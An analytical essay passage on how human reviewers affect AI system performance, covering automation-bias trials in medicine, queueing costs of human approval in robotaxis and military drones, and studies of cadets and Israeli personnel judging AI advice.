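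The override formula leads to the same conclusion. A reviewer who accepts all of the AI's advice scores exactly what the AI scores, and one who accepts all of the right advice but rejects even a little of the wrong advice scores higher. Deference alone therefore cannot bring the combination below the AI-alone baseline.

Deference can easily make the result worse than the human alone. If a nurse who is right 90% of the time always defers to a system that is right 80% of the time, accuracy falls by ten percentage points. When the system is more accurate than the reviewer, a reviewer who always defers adds time and expense but catches no errors. This is especially bad if the institution accepted a weaker system because it expected the reviewer to catch its errors.

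When an AI system covers only part of a job, comparing results with the system's own score can miss some of the harm. Suppose software marks possible tumours on chest scans, and a radiologist who attends to the marks misses a broken rib. The software was never meant to find broken ribs, so a comparison with its score on tumours would not count the missed rib.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports an experiment on how far doctors defer to AI. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original recommendations. Their first-choice diagnosis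 was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

Suppose that every altered recommendation named a wrong diagnosis and every other one a right diagnosis. Copying them all would have made the physicians right in 50% of cases, so they did much better than the advice they received. If they did as well as the other group with their three sound recommendations, they were right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. They resisted much of the bad advice, but it still lowered their accuracy on those cases by nearly 30 percentage points.

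The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the bad advice made physicians perform worse than they would have alone. A simulation with 223 health professionals did make that comparison. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

### Why people check less as systems improve

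Suppose checking a recommendation takes two minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. On average, a reviewer would find one error per 40 minutes of checking if the system is wrong 5% of the time, but only one in more than 33 hours if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. A reviewer with other patients to see would sensibly check the more accurate system less, even without any bias in favour of machines.

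Experience also encourages reviewers to accept the system's answers, because nothing bad happens when they accept a right one and they may never hear about it when they accept a wrong one. Omissions are particularly hard to guard against. A warning gives the reviewer something to inspect, but when the system flags nothing, checking it means repeating the whole search. *Cognitive reshaping* also reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify.

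This decline in checking can cancel the benefit of a better system. Suppose a reviewer never overturns a right answer. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the reviewer checks carefully and catches 90% of the errors, so the final decisions are 99.5% accurate. The institution then buys a system that is right 99% of the time. The reviewer relaxes and catches only 20% of its errors, and accuracy falls to 99.2%. That is still slightly better than the new system alone, but worse than the reviewer and the old system together.

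There is limited direct evidence that an AI system's reliability makes people less careful. The radiologists who came to reject fewer of the AI's blood-clot flags may have been checking less, but there are other possible explanations. Sánchez describes a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before their centres introduced AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after its introduction, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it. Perhaps they had come to rely on the AI's prompts and were searching less carefully. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary a system's reliability while keeping everything else the same.

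### The intensive-care nursing experiment

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers at Ohio State University describe their experiment, one of the largest on how people respond to good and bad AI advice. About 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant giving high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

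The experiment had four conditions:

- no AI
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- the patient's vital signs, with AI annotations marking the relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

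Performance can be 120% worse because the percentages measure how far the AI moved the nurses' concern, relative to how well they distinguished emergencies from other patients without it. Suppose unaided nurses rated their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 4 for other patients. A 100% loss would then be a shift of three points in the wrong direction, enough to make an emergency look like an ordinary patient. With the most misleading predictions, the nurses did mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

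The losses were larger than the gains, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people respond more strongly to bad advice. Nurses who already judge most patients well have more room to get worse than to improve. In the example, a rating of 7 for an emergency can rise by only three points but fall by six.

Whether the tool did more harm than good overall also depends on how often it misleads. If every prediction were as good or as bad as these extremes, and gains and losses mattered equally, the tool would help on average as long as fewer than about a third of its predictions were misleading. Some hospital systems might mislead more often than that. Sánchez cites an evaluation of a sepsis warning model, used at hundreds of American hospitals, which found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Even a tool that helps on average could cause a few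 disastrous mistakes, which is why the Ohio State researchers want hospitals to test performance separately on cases where the AI does well and cases where it does badly.

The nurses got some cases wrong when the AI's predictions were misleading, even though unaided nurses found those cases easy. The algorithm struggled with these cases, so the nurses' strengths seemed to complement its own. Further analysis suggested that the nurses couldn't reliably tell when the AI was right.

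Adding the annotations to the prediction did not significantly change the results. Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect, both when they helped and when they hurt. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) concludes that explanations don't consistently offset poor AI performance. That seems right for this kind of annotation, because an algorithm that has missed a slowly rising heart rate will probably not highlight it either.

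The researchers say that the AI changed how the nurses thought about the patients, and that the nurses were not being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to it, but this is hard to establish from ratings. The participants were mostly students, who may have had less confidence in their own judgement than experienced intensive-care nurses would. The reported percentages compare nurses using the AI with nurses working alone, so they are evidence that nurses did worse with the AI than without it, but they don't show whether the nurses did worse than the AI.

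### A chatbot that outscored the doctors using it

In the nursing experiment, the AI's advice was already on the screen. Doctors using a chatbot have to ask for advice, so they have more ways to end up with worse answers than the AI would have given on its own.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The physicians had an hour to complete up to six cases, all based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored all of this without knowing where each answer had come from.

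Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and physicians without it had 74%. The difference could easily have arisen by chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8 points). When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 themselves, its median score was 92%. This figure is imprecise because they ran each case only three times, and the interval for GPT-4's lead over physicians without it was 2 to 30 points.

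Goh and colleagues suggest that a difference in prompting could explain the gap. The physicians had received no training in how to question GPT-4, and more than half of all participants had never used such a chatbot, had used one only once, or used them less than once a month. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts and gave GPT-4 the full text of each case. Lack of use doesn't explain the result, because the researchers had chat transcripts for 22 of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group, and all 22 had used it.

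Physicians may also have received good suggestions and dismissed them. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure which of these happened. The scoring may have favored GPT-4 too, because it rewarded complete lists of evidence, which a language model produces easily and a doctor with ten minutes per case may not bother to write.

### Where members of the public lost the answer

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

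The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's messages to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition in the conversation. At least another 34 points, more than half of the total loss, were lost after the model had mentioned one to the participant.

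Incomplete questions explain part of the earlier loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two participants whose scenario described a bleed around the brain reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

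The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail.

The later loss came from participants ignoring right answers or picking wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, barely better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

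The participants with a chatbot also did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. On this task, the combination therefore did worse than either the human or the AI alone. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, with around 43% right, while the models alone averaged 56%.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones. This favours long lists, and participants listed only a few conditions.

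Part of the loss also seems to come from conversation itself, even when no human takes part. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, its final answers named a relevant condition in 61% of cases. That is far better than the real people managed, but far below the 95% that the models achieved with the full text. The simulated patient may have left things out too, because it was told to use simple language and keep its messages short.

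### Trained users and redesigned tools

These results are for old models. Goh and colleagues ran their trial in late 2023, and Bean and colleagues ran theirs in autumn 2024. A newer model might respond with a question about the missing symptom instead of a guess. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but they don't know whether users would benefit or whether the gap between the models' test scores and their users' results would grow.

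Some later trials changed how people use the model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians pasted the whole case into a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to make its own assessment, compare it with the clinician's and comment on where they disagreed. The trial used the same cases and scoring method as Goh and colleagues, and the model alone performed about as well as before, but the clinicians gained 7 to 10 points from using it, compared with 2 in the earlier trial. This suggests that much of the earlier problem came from how doctors and the model exchanged information. The comparison isn't perfect, because these clinicians were more used to AI. By the researchers' count, only 8% had never used it before, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

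The new design also lost information. When clinicians entered their own diagnoses along with the case, GPT-4 tended to repeat them, despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. In a sample of 29 such cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model hadn't seen them. A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may get their own opinion back and feel more confident in it.

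Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first avoided this and scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for the patient. But they may have been more inclined to follow the AI when it was wrong. Among clinicians who saw the AI second, scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Another approach spares the doctor from typing. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an assistant that listened to the conversation between doctor and patient, displayed possible diagnoses and suggested further questions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. They included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer. The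 doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, so the gain over normal practice is probably smaller. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

The type of task may also matter. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked on five cases about managing a patient's care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with only conventional resources.

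Training does not always protect users from wrong advice. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but the planted errors still misled them. Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without eliminating it.

All of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are far behind the models of late 2026. A trial with ChatGPT-5.1 was recruiting physicians in March 2026, according to DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial will test whether physicians defer less to wrong answers if they first learn how accurate the model is and then see a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

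### Do written cases favour the machine?

Goh and colleagues warn against concluding from their trial that language models should diagnose patients without a doctor. The trial used written cases, so clinicians had already interviewed and examined the patients, ordered tests and written up the results. Knowing what to ask and which findings to look for is a large part of diagnosis. GPT-4's 92% score therefore depended partly on the clinicians' work, and calling it an AI-alone baseline overstates what the AI could do by itself in a clinic.

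Bean and colleagues' results support this objection, because the models named a relevant condition far less often when they had to get the facts from a member of the public.

If the true AI-alone baseline is lower, doctors who use these systems may fall short of it by less than the trials suggest, or even exceed it. But the objection doesn't explain the whole gap. The physicians using GPT-4 had the same written facts as GPT-4 alone and still scored 16 points lower. The objection also doesn't explain why members of the public left out relevant conditions that the model had just named.

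For a hospital deciding whether a doctor should review an AI's diagnoses, a fairer test would have the AI question the patient itself and receive examination findings and test results only when it asked for them. This would separate the doctor's contribution as a reviewer from the work of collecting the facts, which somebody has to do with or without a reviewer.

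## The cost of waiting for a human decision

A reviewer who never makes a mistake can still lower a system's performance by answering too late. The system has to send a picture of the situation, then wait while the reviewer notices the request, looks at the picture, decides and sends back an answer. If an enemy jams the link, no answer arrives, and a system with a human in the loop does nothing.

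### The SESU simulations

Often-repeated military evidence comes from SESU (System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit), a programme of the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It simulated a company of 200 to 300 soldiers with swarms of highly autonomous drones and ground robots. An expert on the programme said the soldiers constantly wanted to interrupt the robots, according to a conference panel report in Breaking Defense, *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* (2020).

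The article describes three disadvantages of waiting for a human decision. Robots that wait for approval react more slowly. They also can't act when their link to the human is down, and that link has to carry at least a clear picture of the target, often video, while the enemy tries to jam it. Robots that people constantly direct will also use only tactics that people can think of, whereas an AI that has played millions of simulated battles sometimes finds good ones that nobody had considered.

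This is weak evidence of how much waiting for a human decision harms performance. It rests on remarks by one panellist, whom the conference rules didn't allow reporters to name, and the Breaking Defense article gives no scores or number of runs. The panellist predicted that "we're going to lose" if the AI is slowed to human speed. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations*, which draws largely on that article, reports that the slower units did lose to companies with less human involvement. They may have, but Breaking Defense doesn't report it. DARPA's programme page, *SESU*, describes the aims and marks the work as complete but gives no results, and there appear to be no published data that would settle the matter.

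The simulation probably favoured the robots too. Breaking Defense notes that the AI could recognise threats and targets in a "radically simplified" simulation, but not yet in the real world. If the simulated AI rarely mistook a farmer for a soldier, a person would have had few errors to catch, and any delay would appear to bring no benefit. A fairer test would include civilians, friendly troops and decoys, and penalise units for hitting them. It is also unclear how much of the delay came from required approvals and how much from soldiers interrupting when they didn't need to. Training might reduce those unnecessary interruptions without changing any rule.

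Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who opposes autonomous weapons, objected to how people would use such results. He told New Scientist, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine, that partial human oversight would "evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war". To opponents like him, the research looks like an attempt to justify weapons with no oversight. His objection seems to assume that delay does harm, because that harm would push armies towards full autonomy. But it is a good reason to ask for the data before using SESU to argue for a change in the rules.

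The claim about tactics is the least convincing of the three. A commander can approve a plan they would never have thought of, so approval restricts tactics only when people reject what they don't understand. Such a rejection is a wrong override, not a cost of waiting. Even according to the article, most of the AI's strange tactics don't work. The other two costs are real whatever happened in SESU, and simple arithmetic shows how large they can be.

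### Why queues grow so quickly

Suppose a reviewer needs 12 seconds per case on average, and each case needs an answer within 30 seconds. Cases arrive at random, some take longer than others, and the reviewer handles them in order. (In the standard model, the gaps between arrivals and the review times both follow exponential distributions.) If a case arrives every *g* seconds on average, the reviewer is busy for a share *ρ* = 12/*g* of the time. The mean time from a case's arrival to its decision is

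*T* = 12/(1 − *ρ*),

and the share of cases that take longer than 30 seconds is e^(−30/*T*).

| One case every | Reviewer busy | Mean time to a decision | Later than 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 20% | 15 seconds | 14% |
| 30 seconds | 40% | 20 seconds | 22% |
| 20 seconds | 60% | 30 seconds | 37% |
| 15 seconds | 80% | 60 seconds | 61% |
| 13 seconds | 92% | 156 seconds | 83% |

Going from one case every 30 seconds to one every 15 doubles the reviewer's work but triples the mean time to a decision. The reviewer still has enough time for every case on average, but the spare time available to clear a backlog falls from 60% to 20%. After one slow case, or three that arrive together, the queue takes much longer to empty, and every case that arrives in the meantime has to wait as well. If a case arrived exactly every 15 seconds and took exactly 12 seconds to review, no case would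 have to wait in a queue.

By the same arithmetic, at one case every 15 seconds, a second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the mean time to a decision from 60 seconds to about 14, and the share of late decisions from 61% to about 12%. Skipping cases whose deadline has already passed would also help, since this calculation assumes the reviewer answers them anyway.

Requests for a human decision often arrive in bunches, which causes longer waits than random arrivals would. During an outage in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars met dead traffic lights at about the same time. The cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut, but the spike in requests created a backlog,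 and the slow responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That may be plenty on a normal day. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't tell how close the staffing is to its limit. In war, an enemy can deliberately cause a spike in decisions that need a human by launching everything at once.

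### What the system does while it waits

The harm from a late answer depends on what happens when no answer arrives in time. Suppose a share *a* of an AI's proposed actions are right, and the reviewer judges every proposal correctly but answers a share *L* of them too late.

With a human in the loop, the system does not act if the answer is late. Wrong proposals never go through, but a share *L* of the right ones fail, so the share of correct outcomes is 1 − *aL*, where *a* is the share of proposals that are right. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead unless the human objects by the deadline. All the right proposals go through, but so does a share *L* of the wrong ones, so the share of correct outcomes is 1 − (1 − *a*)*L*.

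For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the reviewer from the queueing example would produce these results:

| One case every | AI alone | Perfect reviewer in the loop | Perfect reviewer on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 90% | 80% | 98% |
| 15 seconds | 90% | 45% | 94% |

A flawless reviewer in the loop makes this system perform worse at both rates and halves its performance at the faster one. The same reviewer on the loop can only improve it. Real people on the loop do worse than a flawless reviewer, as the Waymo test driver did in Mountain View.

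These figures treat a missed action and a wrong one as equally bad. At the slower rate, the reviewer in the loop is worth having if a wrong action is more than about twice as bad as a missed one. At the faster rate, a wrong action would have to be about 5.5 times as bad.

A jammed link has the same effect as a late answer. If jamming blocks one request in five, the 80% in the table falls to 66%. A working link adds little delay. The robotaxi companies that gave figures to Senator Markey's office reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, compared with the 12 seconds that the reviewer needs. Even a short delay could matter if the scene changes after the car sends the picture. The senator's office raises this possibility for a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information, but offers no evidence that delay was the cause.

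Several of these companies design their cars to pull over if they can't reach a person in time. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback for a taxi, but a ship under missile attack has no similar option.

Designers can also limit which functions depend on the link to the operator. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes a network of air and sea vehicles that divide tasks among themselves and can carry on with an approved plan if they lose contact with the operator. Firing a weapon still needs a person's approval. Jamming the link would therefore stop the vehicles from attacking new targets but not from searching for them.

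### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Engineers estimate an operator's limit with a measure called *fan-out*. Let *NT* be the time a vehicle can run before it needs help, and *IT* the time an operator needs to help it. One operator can then handle at most *NT*/*IT* + 1 vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that this leaves out the time a vehicle spends waiting for the operator, *WT*, and changed the formula to

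*NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

If a drone can fly for five minutes without help and then needs one minute of attention, the original formula gives a limit of six drones. An average wait of one minute lowers the limit to 3.5.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people, nine of them officers or officer trainees, each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Solving a problem took 81.5 seconds on average, and the wait in the queue averaged 35.0 seconds. The longest delays, averaging 263.7 seconds, came when a drone needed help and the operator hadn't noticed. The queueing example doesn't include this kind of delay, because its reviewer always knows that a case is waiting.

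Including the waits lowered the predicted limit by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software did. The drop was 36% for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. One of the less automated versions warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. This backfired when the workload was high, because operators became absorbed in fixing the schedule and neglected the drones.

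Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time to fit a strike that would normally take hours into 30 minutes. At normal speed, operators would have had more time between problems and could probably have supervised more drones.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared the highest numbers of vehicles that operators had managed in earlier simulations. The limit was around four or five when people had to approve the software's suggestions. It reached eight to 12 only in studies with more automation, which the paper associates with letting software act unless a person vetoes it.

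The comparison doesn't show that dropping the approval step doubles what one person can do. In the study that reached 12, the operators supervised missiles that navigated entirely by themselves, and by the researchers' own classification they still approved decisions about the mission. Automating the navigation may have mattered more than removing approval. In another set of experiments, with up to four drones, people performed better when they had to approve actions than when they could only veto them. The researchers also assigned the levels of automation after the fact, and most of the original studies relied on expert observers to decide whether performance was acceptable.

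One person can direct far more robots by giving orders to the group than by controlling each one. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a DARPA field exercise at a US Army urban training site, in which one commander deployed a swarm of 100 ground and air robots. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the missions succeeded. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* adds that the overload lasted only a few minutes at a time, and that commanders chose a "play" for the swarm, much as a quarterback does, instead of driving each vehicle.

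This doesn't mean that one person could approve 100 robots' attacks one by one. The commanders may also have had help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team in the same DARPA programme that had five human roles, including a separate swarm operator and an engineer who looked after the robots' health.

The limit also depends on how suddenly the work arrives. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones and asked them to name the colour of the one that vanished. People were less accurate when the swarm grew by eight or more drones from one clip to the next than when its size stayed the same. Smaller changes made little difference. The researchers acknowledge that the task was artificial, because software could usually report a missing drone.

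### When guidance is worth the time

In the experiment by Cummings, How and colleagues, people improved on the automation. Operators supervised four vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and attacked hostile ones. The software proposed a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and operators could accept it, change it or add places to search. For comparison, one person accepted every plan within about half a second.

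Operators who guided the software found up to 50% more targets than the obedient operator and searched up to 30% more area. The software could plan only a few steps ahead, while people could see that a distant part of the map hadn't been searched. Their guidance made no measurable difference to tracking, which needs fast and precise calculation, or to the number of hostile targets destroyed. A person had to approve each weapon launch in both conditions, so the experiment can't show how much requiring approval hurt performance.

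The gains come from an analysis of only nine of the 31 participants, who had reviewed plans when the software prompted them and had also performed best. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) found that operators who ignored the prompts and kept forcing new plans increased their own workload and reduced what the vehicles achieved. A unit that could select or train people like the nine might see the full benefit, but one that took whoever was available probably wouldn't.

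Even the nine found fewer targets and searched less area when the software gave them a new plan every 30 seconds instead of every 120. They were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which earlier research found that operators' performance drops. For urgent decisions, though, 70% is too high. In the queueing example, a reviewer who was busy 70% of the time would miss the 30-second deadline in 47% of cases, even if their error rate did not rise.

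### Which decisions can't wait

Missile defence is time-critical. In the Iraq war, Patriot operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, according to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues. A reviewer who needs 12 seconds on average, with review times as variable as in the example, would take more than 15 seconds in about 29% of cases, even with no queue. Requiring approval for each interception could therefore leave a crew undefended, but a 15-second veto gives operators little time to discover that the target is a friendly aircraft.

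Cyber defence is also becoming too fast for people. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes an exercise set in 2027, in which an enemy's AI launches repeated attacks that adapt to the US Army's defences, arguably faster than people can respond. After the exercise, Army officials were considering giving defensive AI more autonomy in wartime. The exercise was a discussion with executives from 14 technology companies rather than a detailed simulation, so it is evidence of what worries officials, but it doesn't measure the harm from waiting for a human decision. Autonomy is still easier to justify in cyber defence than in missile defence, because the Army can reconnect a computer that its software wrongly cut off.

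Most planned strikes, by contrast, leave time for a person to check the target. Cummings and Mitchell note that a real strike commonly takes several hours, so a ten-minute delay would usually matter very little. Faster planning (the next section gives figures from Air Force trials) doesn't by itself make the final approval urgent. A planned strike can become urgent at the end, for example if a bus drives up to the target just before launch. The person then needs to be able to stop the attack quickly, so removing them to save time would make the result worse.

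## Experiments with soldiers and military planners

Most experiments with soldiers and military planners measure how readily people accept an AI's advice, or how fast they plan with and without AI tools. They don't compare a reviewer's results with those of the AI alone. The results are still useful, because a reviewer's effect depends on how often the reviewer accepts wrong advice and rejects right advice.

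### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most detailed figures. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, completed a survey in which they decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken part in a 2022 survey in nine countries.

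Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they judged ten aircraft, with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and was right about half the time.

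The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues counted cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than civilians but no less prone to algorithm aversion, and that both groups are more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

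### Working through the denominators

The cadets' percentages are shares of 516 rounds. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and AI advice came in about 44% of rounds, which gives about 519 easy rounds with advice. So the 516 must be nearly all of those rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 1,580, close to the reported 1,592.

But people can follow wrong advice only when they get it, which happened in about half of these rounds. The table shows the rates recalculated on that basis.

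| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 | 143 |
| Right advice counted as rejected | 229 | 718 |
| Rounds with wrong advice (estimated) | 258 | 796 |
| Share of wrong advice followed | 8% | 18% |
| Share of right advice counted as rejected | 89% | 90% |

The regression by Kahn and colleagues supports the first of these corrections. It uses only the 870 rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets followed the wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), which is still less than half the civilian rate of 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). These are the better figures to quote.

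A bigger problem is that the rejection figures have both groups overruling about 90% of the right advice they received, which is hard to believe. The analysis probably counted participants as rejecting the advice when their first answer was already right and they kept it. The paper describes selecting only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but that would have left far fewer than 516 rounds.

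The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often people rejected right advice when their own first answer was wrong. Cadets were right 77% of the time in practice. If they did as well in the easy rounds, their first answer was wrong in about 59 of the 258 rounds with right advice. They switched in about 29 of those and refused in about 30, so they rejected about half of the right advice that could have helped them. Civilians were right only 52% of the time in practice, and by the same method they rejected about 80% of the right advice that could have helped them. The cadets may therefore have been much better at using right advice as well as at resisting wrong advice, although the two groups look identical in the published figures.

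This estimate depends heavily on the practice scores, which cadets earned without a time limit. If their first answers were correct only 65% of the time in the real rounds, they rejected correct advice in about two-thirds of the cases where it could have helped.

### How good an AI could the cadets improve?

The same estimate gives values for the override formula. With 77% of first answers right, the cadets ended up right in about 69% of the rounds where the AI was wrong (*c*) and wrong in about 12% of the rounds where it was right (*w*). The break-even point is then about 85%, so cadets with these habits would improve a system that was right less often than that and make a more accurate one perform worse. With 65% of first answers right, the break-even point falls to about 71%. For the civilians it is about 47%, so they would make almost any system worth using perform worse.

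These are extrapolations from an AI that was right half the time, and people may treat a better one differently. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Cadets using a more accurate AI might therefore catch fewer of its errors than they did here, which would lower *c*, but they might also overturn fewer of its right answers.

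The experiment measured how readily people change their minds, not the effect of adding a human to an AI. The AI was no better than a coin toss and the humans outperformed it, so nobody would have considered running the AI alone.

### Training, skill or effort?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the cadets' better results, but concede that they can't prove it. Differences in skill and effort are also plausible explanations. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, which suggests that many hadn't understood the task or weren't trying. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick with their answer when an adviser disagrees. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure ability poorly. The groups also answered three years apart, and 57% of the civilians were women, compared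 with 28% of the cadets.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI (6.5%) or a human (6.1%) made almost no difference. The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves.

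Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets' belief in the description was reasonable, but the description gave them no useful information, because the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often. The result does suggest that future officers would pay attention to a system's test record, which would help them only if the record were accurate and described the conditions in which they were using the system.

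### Approving strikes in Israel

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, comes closer to a real targeting decision than friend-or-foe identification in a survey, which puts nobody at risk. The researchers replicated the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for military targeting and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Schneier (2026) reproduces the paper's abstract in *AI for Military Support*.

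One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), describes the results in an essay in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from the AI system than when it came from a human intelligence officer, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars have often assumed, without testing it, that people will rubber-stamp AI targeting recommendations.

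The experiments measured participants' willingness to approve a strike, so they can't show whether the decisions were right. If the AI's recommendations are less reliable than an intelligence officer's, more caution is correct, and calling it aversion is a mistake. Even if both are equally reliable, greater reluctance to act on the AI's recommendation might be sensible when the strike would kill civilians and the participant doesn't know how the system reached its conclusion.

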